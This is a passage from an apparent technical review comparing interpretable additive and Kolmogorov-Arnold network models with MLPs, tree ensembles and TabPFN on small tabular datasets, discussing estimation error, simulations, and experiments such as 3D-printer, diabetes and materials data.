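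Stone's rates extend the comparison to ten inputs. If the closest additive function differs from the target by a mean square of $\delta^2$, the additive model's error is about $\delta^2+n^{-4/5}$, again ignoring constants. A method that assumes only smoothness has error $n^{-2/7}$, so at 10,000 examples the additive model has lower error if $\delta^2$ is below about 0.07. If a method reaches $n^{-2/3}$ by learning that the inputs combine in pairs, the additive model has lower error only if $\delta^2$ is below about 0.0015. At 100 examples, these limits are about 0.24 and 0.02.

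Much of the disagreement over small data is about whether a deep network can find a simple layered structure from the available examples. If it can, an additive model predicts better only when the true function is nearly additive. If the network has to learn an arbitrary ten-input function instead, an additive model can be badly wrong about the function's form and still predict better. The theorems show that networks can find layered structure with enough data, but they give no useful estimate of how much is enough.

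### When requiring a readable model improves accuracy

Dziugaite and colleagues describe the same crossover for yes/no predictions. They measure the size of a class of models by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. When the prediction depends on whether a weighted sum of fixed functions is positive, the VC dimension equals the number of coefficients, which is 13 for the additive model above and 49 for the grid. The grid can therefore fit any pattern of outcomes, even a random one, on some sets of 49 patients, so a perfect fit to such a set is no evidence that it has learned anything.

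For a class with VC dimension $V$, the estimation error is at most of order $\sqrt{V/n}$, plus a term for the chance of an unlucky sample. When $n$ is much larger than the larger class's VC dimension, both classes have little estimation error, so requiring a readable model can hardly improve accuracy and may lower it. The requirement can improve accuracy when $n$ is not much larger than that dimension. In the two-input example, restricting the model to sums of curves improves accuracy at 100 examples and reduces it at 1,000.

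The VC dimension can exaggerate the advantage of the smaller model class because it ignores how the data are distributed. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that a very large class may still behave like a small one on a particular dataset. Its estimation error is then already low, so restricting the class to readable models can reduce that error only slightly. The number of weights in a network is therefore a poor predictor of how badly it will overfit.

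*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) uses the same framework and locates the trade-off in cases where no interpretable model is among the accurate ones. In those cases, choosing an interpretable model reduces accuracy. But which models are accurate depends on the sample size if we judge them by how well they predict after fitting. With 100 examples of $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$, the additive model is the more accurate of the two, so choosing the interpretable model improves accuracy.

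Classes of readable models can need less data even when they are hard to search. For the short "A or B or C" rules, Dziugaite and colleagues give the number of examples needed as roughly proportional to $3N$, where $N$ is the number of yes/no inputs. The longer equivalent form needs a number proportional to $N^3$, which is about 130 times as many examples with 20 inputs. A hospital with few patients and a fast computer might therefore prefer to search for the short rule, although the search is not guaranteed to finish in reasonable time.

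In practice, it is hard to meet the condition that the training data play no part in deciding which models are readable. A modeller who fixes an additive model in advance meets it. One who trains a KAN and prunes it until the plots look simple has used the same 100 examples to choose the class. So has one who searches 45 pairs of variables for the most promising interaction. The effective class then includes every model the procedure could have produced, so it is much larger than the final plots suggest. Dziugaite and colleagues leave the statistical penalty for such choices as an open problem.

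## Simulations in which the true function is known

In a simulation, the experimenter chooses the true function, computes its values at random inputs and adds noise. The experimenter can then measure how far each fitted model is from the true function. With real data, researchers can only compare predictions with noisy outcomes, and the noise hides differences between models. If the noise variance is 0.0025, models with true squared errors of 0.0001 and 0.01 have test errors of about 0.0026 and 0.0125, so a hundredfold difference in true error becomes a less than fivefold difference in test error.

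The experimenter also controls the structure of the true function and, unlike a hospital studying real patients, can remove an interaction between age and blood pressure to see which model benefits.

### A KAN that starts with the right form

Liu, Chatzi and Lai tested their convergence theorem on three targets built from a wavy curve $\psi$ of known smoothness ($r=2$ in the main experiments). They rescaled each target to have variance 1 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. A slope of −0.86 in the table means the error fell as $n^{-0.86}$. The last column gives the median ratio of the two models' squared errors.

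| Target | Formula | KAN slope | MLP slope | MLP error / KAN error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, 5 inputs | $\sin\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}\sum_j\psi(x_j)\big)$ | −0.86 | −0.95 | 123 |
| Multiplicative, 2 inputs | $g\big((1+\tfrac12\psi(x_1))(1+\tfrac12\psi(x_2))\big)$ | −0.85 | −0.68 | 4.1 |
| Univariate, 1 input | $\psi(x)$ | −0.87 | −0.77 | 1.4 |

"Additive" here describes only the sum inside the sine. The sine makes the inputs interact, so an ordinary additive model could not represent this target exactly.

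The sample sizes ran from 400 to 25,600, with ten simulated data sets at each size. Liu, Chatzi and Lai measured the error on 20,000 noise-free points. The KANs used cubic splines with 7 knots per curve at the smallest size and 14 at the largest. The MLP had 128 units per layer and a depth of three.

Both models improved at similar rates, so their errors differed mostly by a constant factor. On the additive target, the ratio of the MLP's error to the KAN's stayed between 91 and 189 while the error fell 38-fold. If the MLP's error kept falling at the same rates, it would need about 160 times as many examples to match the KAN on the additive target, 8 times as many on the multiplicative one and 1.5 times as many on the univariate one.

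Three other methods also did much worse than the KAN on the additive target. A network with sine activations had a median of 47 times the KAN's error. Kernel ridge regression, which smooths over all inputs at once without assuming any structure, had 166 times the KAN's error, and nearest-neighbour averaging had about 1,000 times the KAN's error.

Kernel ridge regression nevertheless improved as fast as the KAN with five inputs, with a slope of −0.95 against −0.94. With 20 inputs, its slope was −0.18, close to the −0.17 that Stone's limit gives for functions that are merely smooth, while the KAN's was −1.14. Doubling the data therefore cut the KAN's error by more than half but the kernel method's by only 12%. This comparison across dimensions left out the MLP, so it doesn't show whether a deep network would also have improved more slowly than the KAN.

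### What the KAN already knew

The 123-fold gap reflects the value of correct prior structure more than that of splines. Liu, Chatzi and Lai fitted each target with a KAN of exactly the matching form, so on the additive target the KAN only had to estimate five inner curves and one outer curve, while the MLP had to learn that form from the data. The gap nearly disappeared on the univariate target, which had no such form to learn.

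They also tried a KAN with one unnecessary multiplicative unit on the additive target. This KAN could still represent the true function by setting the extra unit to zero, but its median error was 5.6 times that of the matched KAN. That would still be roughly one-twentieth of the MLP's median error. They did not fit a KAN whose form excluded the true function.

Tuning may also account for part of the gap. The sine network's inventors recommend a frequency setting of 30. With 6,400 examples, that setting gave an error of 1.01, no better than predicting the mean, while a setting of 3 gave an error of 0.0016. Liu, Chatzi and Lai chose the better setting for the sine network, but they ran the MLP with a single architecture and training budget.

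When Liu, Chatzi and Lai chose the number of knots by cross-validation, the error was at most 24% higher than with the rule that uses the true smoothness $r$, and at the largest sample size it was 31% lower. Limits on the size of the curves matter more when data are scarce. With 400 examples and 26 knots per curve, the KAN had 180 coefficients and almost no data to fit some stretches of the outer curve. Removing the limits in this setting raised the error by a median factor of 18.

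### Letting the inputs mix

Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks: Curse of Dimensionality and Structural Bias*, varied the structure of the target function step by step. Each target was a sum of components that each applied a fixed curve, such as a square, to a weighted sum of $s$ inputs. The target is additive when $s=1$, and the inputs can interact when $s$ is larger.

For squares of sums with 16 possible inputs, KANs clearly beat MLPs at moderate parameter budgets when each component used a single input ($s=1$). The advantage shrank sharply when each component mixed several inputs, and MLPs generally did better on the mixed targets at the tightest budgets. At the largest budget, KANs were ahead again on all of these targets.

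Part of the explanation is the number of coefficients a KAN needs. A KAN can represent a squared sum exactly, with straight lines as its inner curves, but it stores every line as a full spline. For 16 components of 16 inputs each, cubic splines on five intervals use 2,048 coefficients to describe lines that 256 weights could describe. Ni, Guo and colleagues varied the number of parameters, not the number of examples, so their result is only indirect evidence about small samples. It does show that a KAN doesn't necessarily have an advantage when the true function is a composition of smooth curves.

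They also revisited four target functions from the original KAN paper, on which trained KANs had improved steadily with size while trained MLPs had levelled off. They built a KAN for each target directly from its formula, then rewrote it as an MLP whose fixed nonlinear function is the cube of the ReLU. The MLPs computed the same functions, though with more parameters, so the earlier plateaus don't reflect a limit on what MLPs can represent.

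### Eight processes and three black boxes

An older study, *Performance and Interpretability Comparisons of Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms* (Liu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2022), covers a wider range of targets, using data generated from eight functions of 5 to 20 inputs. It compares a ReLU network with two methods built from decision trees, boosting and random forests. A decision tree splits the data on one input at a time and predicts a constant in each group. Boosting adds small trees one after another, each correcting the errors left by the previous ones. A random forest averages many deep trees grown on resampled data.

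The table shows each method's mean squared error on test data minus the error of the true function, for independent inputs, 50,000 examples and a noise variance of 1.

| Process | Example of a term | Boosted trees | Network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $x_1$ | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| Linear with squares and products | $x_1x_2$ | 0.15 | 0.04 | 2.01 |
| Smooth additive | $x_2^2$ | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
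| Additive with jumps | 1 if $x_7<1$, else 0 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Additive with interactions everywhere | $x_1x_2x_3$ | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Jumpy with local interactions | $\max(1,\,x_6+x_7)$ | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Curves of weighted sums | $\exp(x_{11}+\dots+\tfrac12x_{15})$ | 1.82 | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Complex mixture | $x_1^2x_6$ | 0.78 | 0.70 | 2.04 |

Boosted trees did best on the two processes with jumps, because a tree can place a jump with a single split. The network's advantage was largest on curved functions of weighted sums. A ReLU unit bends along a line in any direction, whereas a tree must approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase of splits. Tree predictions also flatten out at the edges of the data, which makes them less accurate on straight lines and parabolas. Random forests came last on all eight processes. Liu, Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that the tuned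 trees were too shallow to recover the full structure.

They conclude that networks suit smooth functions and boosted trees suit jumpy ones, but the pattern has exceptions. With 500,000 examples, boosted trees beat the network on the smooth additive process by 0.04 to 0.08. That function isn't smooth everywhere, because its $\log(|x_3|+1)$ term has a kink at zero. On the jumpy process with local interactions, the network overtook boosted trees at 500,000 examples when the inputs were independent, but not when they were correlated.

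The study included no spline model, although three of the eight processes are additive. On the smooth additive process, a spline model with ten inputs and ten coefficients per curve would have an estimation error of about 91/50,000, or 0.002, plus a small error near the kinks. Both leading methods had an error of 0.08. The spline model's advantage here again comes from knowing the form, and the same model would have missed every interaction in the other processes.

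The study is weak evidence for a small hospital with data on 100 patients, since even its smaller samples have 50,000 examples. Its results for yes/no outcomes may be more relevant to readmission. For these outcomes, Liu, Mukherjee and colleagues measured the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. With 50,000 examples and independent inputs, the AUCs of the network and boosted trees were within 0.01 of each other on seven of the eight processes. On the other process, curves of weighted sums, the network scored 0.769 and boosted trees 0.705.

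### When the model must find the interactions

In *GAMI-Net*, Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2020) tested several models on a harder and more realistic task. Their target has two single-input curves and two pair terms, one of which is $3\sin(2\pi x_3x_4)$. It depends on six inputs, and the data include 94 others that have no effect. Their own model, also called GAMI-Net, is an additive model with pair terms, in which a small neural network fits each curve or surface. It searches for promising pairs with the method of Lou and colleagues, fits up to 20 of them and drops those that don't improve predictions on held-out data.

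The explainable boosting machine (EBM) also adds together curves and pair terms, but builds them from small trees. In these simulations it kept all 100 single-input effects and 20 pairs. The spline model had no pair terms, so its structure did not match the true function. The table gives root-mean-square errors on noisy test data with uniformly distributed inputs. A perfect model would score about 1.

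| Examples | GAMI-Net | EBM | Additive splines | MLP | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.71 | 2.59 | 3.00 | 3.20 | 2.38 |
| 2,000 | 1.24 | 2.53 | 2.89 | 3.05 | 2.08 |
| 10,000 | 1.04 | 1.80 | 2.45 | 2.62 | 1.63 |

The most accurate model at every training-set size was an interpretable one. With 10,000 examples, GAMI-Net found all six single-input effects and both interacting pairs. Subtracting the noise variance from each model's squared score leaves an error of about 0.09 for GAMI-Net, 1.7 for boosted trees, 5.0 for the splines and 5.8 for the MLP.

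The spline model beat the MLP in ten of the twelve combinations of sample size and input distribution, even though its additive structure did not match the true function. The MLP had nearly 5,000 weights, most of them attached to inputs that have no effect. But boosted trees beat the splines in all twelve combinations, so the splines' success against one fixed MLP is weak evidence about black boxes in general. At 1,000 examples, the splines and a model made of straight lines both scored 3.00.

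Finding the structure also takes data. The standard deviation of GAMI-Net's score across repetitions was 0.40 at 1,000 examples and 0.02 at 10,000. One likely reason is that the search sometimes missed a real interaction between two inputs or kept a false one. EBM, which didn't prune, attributed more than 10% of its total effect to inputs that have no effect.

More recent simulations support the same conclusion. *Rational ANOVA Networks* (2026) uses a target function with four inputs, made of four sine curves and one product. A model with only single-input effects had a test error of 0.245. Adding random pairs of inputs lowered the error gradually, while adding the pairs whose inputs most affect each other's slopes recovered the true form with only a few pairs. However, four inputs form only six pairs, so this search was easy.

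Fifty inputs can form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. In *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA model* (2025), two methods that give every term its own network could not include triples because they would have needed too much computation. On three known functions, a Bayesian model that avoids this problem ranked the true terms above the false ones most reliably, including terms with three inputs.

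A wrong structure sometimes makes little difference to the width of confidence intervals. *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) deliberately fits an additive model to a three-input function in which $x_1$ interacts with both other inputs, and compares it with a neural network. After calibration, the network's intervals were only slightly narrower. But interval width doesn't measure distance from the true function, so the additive model could still have had the wrong shape.

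### How typical the favourable targets are

A simulation can show which model performs best on a given function, but not how often functions of that kind occur in hospital data. The researchers chose their target functions rather than sampling them from real problems. Yang and colleagues chose a function that GAMI-Net can represent, with no interactions among more than two variables. Liu, Mukherjee and colleagues set the coefficients so that no single term accounted for more than 40% of the variance, although in a real data set one laboratory value might dominate.

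Small choices in the design of a simulation can decide its outcome. Liu, Chatzi and Lai found that lining up the peaks of their sine waves would have made the approximation error less than a ten-thousandth of the estimation error. The fitted slope would then have agreed with their theorem, but this agreement would not have tested the theorem.

Analysts rarely know the form of the function they are estimating. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025), a systematic review, notes that complex interactions are hard to estimate with splines, so analysts often leave them out. A typical spline model may therefore be closer to the additive model that Yang and colleagues fitted than to the KANs that started with the right form. How much accuracy it loses depends on the size of the missing interactions, which accounted for a seventh of the variance in the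 earlier two-input example and most of the remaining error in *GAMI-Net*.

These simulations also don't cover samples as small as 100 patients. The smallest sample is 400 examples in Liu, Chatzi and Lai, 1,000 in Yang and colleagues, and 50,000 in Liu, Mukherjee and colleagues. Real data sets of about 100 patients provide more direct evidence.

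## Experiments on small real data sets

With real data, nobody knows the right form for a KAN in advance, and the model may have to learn the shape of every curve from a few dozen examples. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Low-Data Regimes* (Pourkamali-Anaraki, 2024) tested KANs under these conditions and found that small MLPs predicted better.

### A hundred printed parts

His smallest real data set describes 104 parts made by three models of 3D printer. The networks had to identify the printer from three mechanical properties of the part, such as its tensile strength, and four print settings, such as the temperature. He trained each network on 70% of the parts, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 25 times with new splits and new starting weights.

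The MLPs reached a median accuracy of 0.906, or 29 of the 32 test parts correct. The best KANs, with one hidden layer, had a median of 0.531, or 17 parts correct. Guessing would get about 11 right. Some KAN runs did worse than guessing, and others were close to perfect.

The table gives median accuracies for networks with three hidden layers.

| Data | Examples | Inputs | MLP | KAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
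| Simulated clusters | 1,000 | 2 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Simulated clusters | 100 | 2 | near 1 | 0.983 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 30 | 0.976 | 0.947 |
| 3D printers | 104 | 7 | 0.906 | 0.406 |

The simulated data have two classes, each made of two separate clusters. With 1,000 points, KANs and MLPs performed almost equally well. With 100 points, the accuracy of the worst three-layer KAN run fell from 0.973 to 0.933, while the MLPs did about as well as before. The breast-cancer task was to distinguish malignant from benign tumours using measurements of cell images. The typical KAN misclassified about five more of the 171 test cases than the typical MLP.

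The MLPs used a slightly nonstandard activation function, $x/(1+e^{-\beta x})$, with a separate trainable $\beta$ for each neuron. The function is a straight line at $\beta=0$ and close to a ReLU when $\beta$ is large, and it adds only one parameter per neuron. On the printer data, the MLPs had 27 to 43 parameters, fewer than the 72 parts in the training set. The KANs had roughly ten times as many parameters as the MLPs. Even the shallowest KAN had 20 connections with six spline coefficients each, or 120 coefficients, not counting its other parameters.

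Pourkamali-Anaraki concludes that such flexible curves are a disadvantage when data are scarce. This fits the theory, since estimation error grows with the number of coefficients. But several features of the experimental design could also explain the result.

He trained every network for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) at a single learning rate of 0.05. If those settings suit MLPs better than KANs, the KANs will do badly for a reason unrelated to splines. The very wide spread between KAN runs on the printer data suggests that training sometimes failed completely, but distinguishing this from overfitting would require the accuracy on the training parts. Every hidden layer also had only two nodes, so the networks had to compress seven or 30 inputs into two numbers.

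The MLPs had activation functions designed for the comparison, while the KANs mostly kept their default settings. The only KAN setting he varied was the degree of the splines, which affected accuracy. On the breast-cancer data with two hidden layers, median accuracy was 0.959 with quadratic splines and 0.929 with fifth-degree splines. The MLP scored 0.965, so the best KAN was behind by one case in 171. On the printer data, the KANs still did poorly when he changed the degree. Even with linear splines, many runs scored below 0.8. He calls for tests of other learning rates, training lengths and grid sizes.

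The winning model was also hardly a flexible deep network. Logistic regression with seven inputs and three classes has 24 parameters, only three fewer than his smallest MLP. The result is therefore evidence for small models over large ones, but not against additive splines, which he did not test.

### How a roughness penalty lowers the count

The settings he lists do not include a penalty on bending. Such a penalty limits how freely the spline coefficients can fit noise, so a curve with many coefficients can behave as if it had few.

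A classical smoothing spline minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-s(x_i)\big)^2+\lambda\int s''(x)^2\,dx$$

The first part measures how badly the curve fits the data, and the second measures how much it bends. The modeller sets $\lambda$, usually by cross-validation. At $\lambda=0$ the penalty has no effect. As $\lambda$ grows, the curve approaches a straight line, which has two coefficients.

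The arithmetic is simplest for a repeating curve made of waves instead of spline pieces. Suppose the curve is a constant plus sine and cosine waves with 1 to 10 cycles, which makes 21 coefficients, and the data lie at evenly spaced points. A wave with $k$ cycles has $k^4$ times the bending penalty of a wave of the same height with one cycle. The penalised fit multiplies each wave's unpenalised coefficient by

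$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda(2\pi k)^4}$$

If the modeller sets $\lambda(2\pi)^4=0.01$, the multiplier is 0.99 for one cycle, 0.86 for two, 0.55 for three, 0.28 for four and 0.01 for ten. The slow waves survive almost unchanged and the fast ones nearly vanish. Statisticians define the effective number of parameters as the sum of the multipliers:

$$1+2\sum_{k=1}^{10}\frac{1}{1+0.01\,k^4}\approx 7.0$$

The 21 coefficients therefore count as about seven. This effective number also measures how much the fitted values follow their own observations. If we raise each observation by 1 in turn and add up how far the curve moves at that point, we get 7.0.

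Suppose the true curve is $\sin(2\pi x)$, with 100 examples and noise of standard deviation 0.1. The penalty reduces the average squared error from 0.0021 to about 0.0006, including 0.00005 that arises because the penalty slightly flattens the wave. An analyst who allows far too many coefficients therefore loses little accuracy if the penalty is about right.

The calculation is exact for an additive model with fixed penalties but only a guide for a KAN. Still, it shows why a raw parameter count (192 for a KAN and 27 for an MLP in the simulated test) is a poor measure of how much a penalised model can overfit. Pourkamali-Anaraki has good evidence against default, unpenalised KANs with 72 training examples, but we can't tell from his experiments how much of the gap a penalty and some tuning would have closed.

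### Tuned KANs and random forests

A larger study did tune them. In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks Applied to Materials Property Prediction*, Jacobs, Schultz and Morgan (2026) compared KANs with random forests on 33 materials properties, with 137 to 9,646 examples each. They chose random forests because, on small materials data sets, these often predict better than MLPs and almost always take less work to fit.

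The KANs initially had the shape that Kolmogorov's theorem suggests, which for 25 inputs means 51 hidden nodes and 1,326 curves. On the smallest data set, that is about twelve curves per training example. Two of the 33 data sets could not be fitted adequately. Of the remaining 31, random forests had the lower error on 19, by 36% on average, and KANs had the lower error on 12, by 8.5% on average.

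The difference is clearer on small samples. Nine of the data sets have fewer than 500 examples, and the random forest won on eight of them. Even these results overstate the KANs' performance, because Jacobs and colleagues trained each KAN for two lengths of time and reported whichever gave the lower test error. They also dropped splits on which the error was unusually far from the average, because KANs sometimes failed numerically.

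Tuning made the KANs competitive. The table covers the four data sets with fewer than 500 examples for which Jacobs and colleagues tuned the number of nodes and layers by hand. Errors are fractions of the property's standard deviation, so always predicting the average would give an error of about 1.

| Property | Examples | Random forest | Standard KAN | Tuned KAN | Curves in tuned KAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
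| Steel yield strength | 312 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 494 |
| Heusler alloy magnetization | 370 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 338 |
| High-entropy alloy hardness | 370 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 1,991 |
| Diffusion of dissolved atoms | 408 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 6,119 |

An automatic search then covered 24 data sets and also varied the number of spline intervals, their degree and the weight of a penalty on complex curves. Manual or automatic tuning improved the KANs on 15 of the 24. On those 15, the average error fell from 0.53 to 0.44, compared with 0.43 for random forests. The search varied all the settings at once, so its results don't isolate the effect of the penalty. It also allowed networks with no hidden layer, which are additive spline models, but the averages don't separate these from the other networks.

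Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned and scored the KANs on overlapping data, which can make the models look more accurate than they are. When they held back a fifth of the diffusion data before tuning by hand, the error on that fifth was 0.32 electronvolts, almost the same as the 0.31 from cross-validation. This suggests that the overlap had little effect on the score for this data set. They still recommend starting with random forests or boosted trees on small data sets, and trying KANs when a simple, readable model is desirable.

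But the KANs that matched random forests weren't readable, because nobody can read 494 curves, let alone 6,119. To build a readable version, Jacobs and colleagues used a larger data set of 4,535 measurements of how radiation makes the steel of nuclear reactor vessels brittle. They aimed to predict the shift in the temperature at which the steel turns from ductile to brittle.

| Model | Size | Typical error |
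|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of deep networks | over 10 million parameters | 12.2 °C |
| Tuned KAN | 2,145 curves | 12.4 °C |
| Random forest | – | 13.3 °C |
| Tiny KANs | 9 to 18 curves | 17.2–17.8 °C |
| Formula by specialists | 26 parameters | 17.5 °C |

The tiny KANs took hours to build and matched the formula already in use, which specialists had spent years developing. But their error was about 40% higher than the large KAN's. On a subset of the data, turning a tiny KAN's curves into one written formula raised the error further, from 12.7 to 14.4 °C, compared with 13.4 °C for the specialists' formula. With several thousand examples, making the KAN readable therefore reduced its accuracy on this problem.

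### Mixed results against MLPs

Other direct comparisons with MLPs mostly favour KANs, by small margins. *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) compared the two on 12 benchmark data sets. KANs had higher test accuracy on all six with ordinary two-class or multi-class outcomes, on two of the three with ordered classes, and on one of the three where an example can have several labels.

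The KAN's advantage over the MLP varied widely. On predicting student dropout, the KAN scored 0.715 and the MLP 0.713. On employability, the scores were 0.669 and 0.621. The MLP did better on Balance Scale, a standard set of 625 examples, scoring 0.859 to the KAN's 0.848. Nine wins out of 12 are some evidence for KANs, but differences as small as the one on dropout could easily come from the choice of test cases.

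Adjustments to the MLP can also eliminate a KAN's advantage. *Kolmogorov Arnold Networks (KANs) for Imbalanced Data* (Yadav and Vijay, 2025) compares KANs and MLPs on ten data sets in which one class is rare, as readmitted patients may be. KANs did better on the raw data. Standard remedies, such as resampling the data to balance the classes, helped the MLPs slightly and made the KANs considerably worse. MLPs with these remedies performed as well as KANs and used far fewer computing resources.

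KANs need few examples to learn a smooth formula from data without noise. Riehl, El-Baklish and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficiency of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, trained KANs and MLPs on 27 physics formulas with 10 to 1,000 examples each. KANs began to outperform MLPs at about 50 examples. At that size, the best KANs had an average error of 0.163 standard deviations and the best MLPs 0.200. At 1,000 examples, the errors were 0.060 and 0.127.

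This seems to contradict the printer results, where KANs failed with 72 training examples. But Riehl and colleagues searched for good model sizes and training settings, and physics formulas are close to ideal targets for a KAN. Records of printed parts or patients are noisy and lack many of the variables that matter, so a hospital's problem is more like the printer study's than like fitting a physics formula.

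A KAN also did well at predicting a radio signal from the early universe, though the data set was not small. Hydrogen from that period emitted radio waves with a wavelength of 21 cm, and simulations of the signal are too slow to run hundreds of thousands of times. In *The Wrath of KAN*, Dorigo Jones, Reyes and colleagues (2025) trained a KAN to imitate one such simulation from 24,562 examples with seven inputs. Its average error was 0.25%, compared with 0.22% for the most accurate earlier model, a recurrent network, but the KAN trained about 75 times faster.

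These results are impressive for a noise-free physical system with plentiful data, but we can't infer from them how well the network would perform with a few hundred observations. The network also contains 37,389 curves, and Dorigo Jones and colleagues plot only the 308 in the first layer. The size of those curves indicated which physical inputs matter most, but their shapes can change between training runs.

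### Boosting small KANs

Boosting is another way to control flexibility. *GB–KAN* (Mohr and Frochte, 2026) boosts small KANs instead of small trees. The method adds only a fraction of each new KAN, typically 5% or 10%, and stops when the error on held-out data no longer improves. Stopping early leaves the fast wiggles mostly unfitted, much as a penalty would.

The data include ten measurements, such as age, body mass index and blood pressure, for each of 442 diabetes patients. The task is to predict how far the disease has progressed after a year. The table shows root-mean-square errors from five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set.

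| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| Boosted KANs | 53.8 |
| Ridge regression (straight lines with a penalty) | 54.8 |
| Random forest | 57.6 |
| MLP | 59.4 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 60.5 |
| TabTransformer (a deep network for tables) | 67.7 |

On these 442 patients, the more flexible models were all less accurate than linear models, as the theory of estimation error would predict. Fitting curves added little, however. Boosted KANs beat ridge regression by only 2%, and Mohr and Frochte report no confidence intervals. The order changed on 20,640 examples of Californian house prices, where XGBoost explained 85% of the variance, boosted KANs 82% and linear models 60%.

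The breast-cancer data that Pourkamali-Anaraki used gave a different ranking here. Boosted KANs had an AUC of 0.997 and an MLP 0.996. The KANs also had a lower log-loss (0.074 against 0.102), so their predicted probabilities were better. The two studies use different measures and splits, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but whether KANs outperform MLPs on these 569 cases evidently depends on how the KANs are trained.

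Mohr and Frochte also define a penalty that adds up the jumps between neighbouring spline coefficients:

$$\sum_m|\alpha_{m+1}-\alpha_m|$$

The penalty pulls each curve towards a constant, so it discourages any rise or fall as well as bending. It is off unless stated otherwise. In the experiments on the breast-cancer data, the number of knots and hidden nodes had a negligible effect, while the learning rate and number of rounds mattered a great deal. This is what one would expect if early stopping, rather than the number of coefficients, determines how flexible the model is.

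How readable the result is depends on whether the nodes in each small KAN only add. If they do, the sequence reduces to one curve per input, because a sum of splines on the same knots is another spline. The model is then an ordinary additive model fitted in small steps. Mohr and Frochte also let the nodes apply a ReLU, which makes the inputs interact, and a plotted curve then holds only for fixed values of the other inputs. Their accuracy tables include no ordinary additive model, so we can't tell from them whether boosting KANs improves on one.

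### Networks pretrained on synthetic tables

The strongest competitor to additive models on small tables is TabPFN, a deep network that its developers trained in advance, using only artificial tables. It is a transformer, the type of network that also underlies language models.

In each round of training, a program draws a random rule that links some inputs to an outcome and uses the rule to generate a table. It then hides the outcomes of some rows. The network receives the complete rows, predicts the hidden outcomes and adjusts its weights according to its errors. Because each round uses a new table with a new rule, the network can't succeed by memorising one table and has to learn a general procedure for predicting outcomes from examples.

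After this training, the weights no longer change. The hospital would enter the records of its 100 patients, including who was readmitted, together with the five measurements of a new patient. The network would then return the probability that this patient will be readmitted. This is called in-context learning because the examples are part of the input.

If $D$ is the hospital's table and $x$ the new patient's measurements, the network approximates

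$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,f)\;p(f\mid D)\,df$$

The formula averages the predictions of every rule $f$ that the program might have drawn, giving more weight to rules that fit the hospital's table. Many rules fit when the table has few patients, so the averaged prediction is uncertain, but fewer rules remain plausible as the number of patients grows.

This explains how a network with millions of weights can work with 100 examples. None of the weights are fitted to the hospital's data, so the weights add nothing to the estimation error. The network's assumptions come from the program that generated the tables, rather than from a statistician's choice of smooth, additive curves. These assumptions help a great deal if data from real patients resemble the tables, but if they don't, 100 patients may be too few to correct the assumptions.

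*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that TabPFN version 2 handles up to 10,000 examples and 500 inputs, and version 2.5 up to 50,000 examples and 2,000 inputs. TabICL is a similar network for larger tables. *Tabular foundation models for non-tabular tasks* (2026) lists its successor TabICLv2 and Google's TabFM among the newest models of this kind.

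Most current results compare these networks with boosted trees. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) includes small medical data sets on diabetes, heart disease and breast cancer.

| Table | XGBoost | TabPFNv2 | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.828 | 0.844 | 0.842 |
| Heart disease | 0.885 | 0.900 | 0.901 |

The leads are no larger than the standard deviations, which range from 0.02 to 0.04. On the breast cancer data, TabPFNv2 led 0.995 to 0.988. On two intensive care databases, MIMIC and eICU, XGBoost beat TabPFNv2 by about 0.05.

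The lead on small tables looks more convincing across many data sets. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 beat the best boosted trees on 13 of 14 loan-default data sets, by 0.015 in AUC on average. The relative gain shrank by about 1.3 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of rows. The data sets also differ in many other ways, so this trend alone doesn't prove that small samples caused the larger gains. But a separate experiment that varied the sample size within each data set gave consistent results.

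Comparisons with additive models are rarer. Jia and colleagues ranked six models from 1 (best) to 6 (worst) on each regression data set with fewer than 2,000 examples and fewer than ten inputs.

| Model | Average rank, by absolute error |
|---|---|
| TabPFN | 1.63 |
| EBM with four interactions | 2.26 |
| XGBoost | 3.30 |
| Linear regression | 4.33 |
| Additive splines (PyGAM) with four interactions | 4.65 |
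| Single decision tree | 4.78 |

On small tables, the EBM, the additive model built from small trees, ranked second, behind TabPFN and ahead of XGBoost. A model that a person can plot thus beat a standard black box but lost to a newer one. Ranks don't measure the size of these gaps, since a model that always loses narrowly gets the same rank as one that always loses badly.

PyGAM, a program for fitting additive splines, ranked below linear models even though it had the same four interactions as the EBM. Poorly chosen penalties may explain some of this, because penalties strongly affect a spline's effective size. Still, the result suggests that additive models made of splines won't necessarily do well on small tables just because other additive models do.

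TabPFN itself produces nothing a doctor can plot, because each prediction depends on the new patient and all 100 earlier ones, through many layers of weights. Researchers are trying to make such networks readable. *GAMformer*, a 2024 paper by Mueller and colleagues, uses in-context learning to produce an additive model, and *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) aims to predict with local linear models.

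### Using a pretrained network to choose interactions

Jia and colleagues keep the additive model and use TabPFN only to choose its interactions, a method they call TabDistill. The additive model learns its curves from the original data, whereas distillation usually means training a simple model to copy a complex one.

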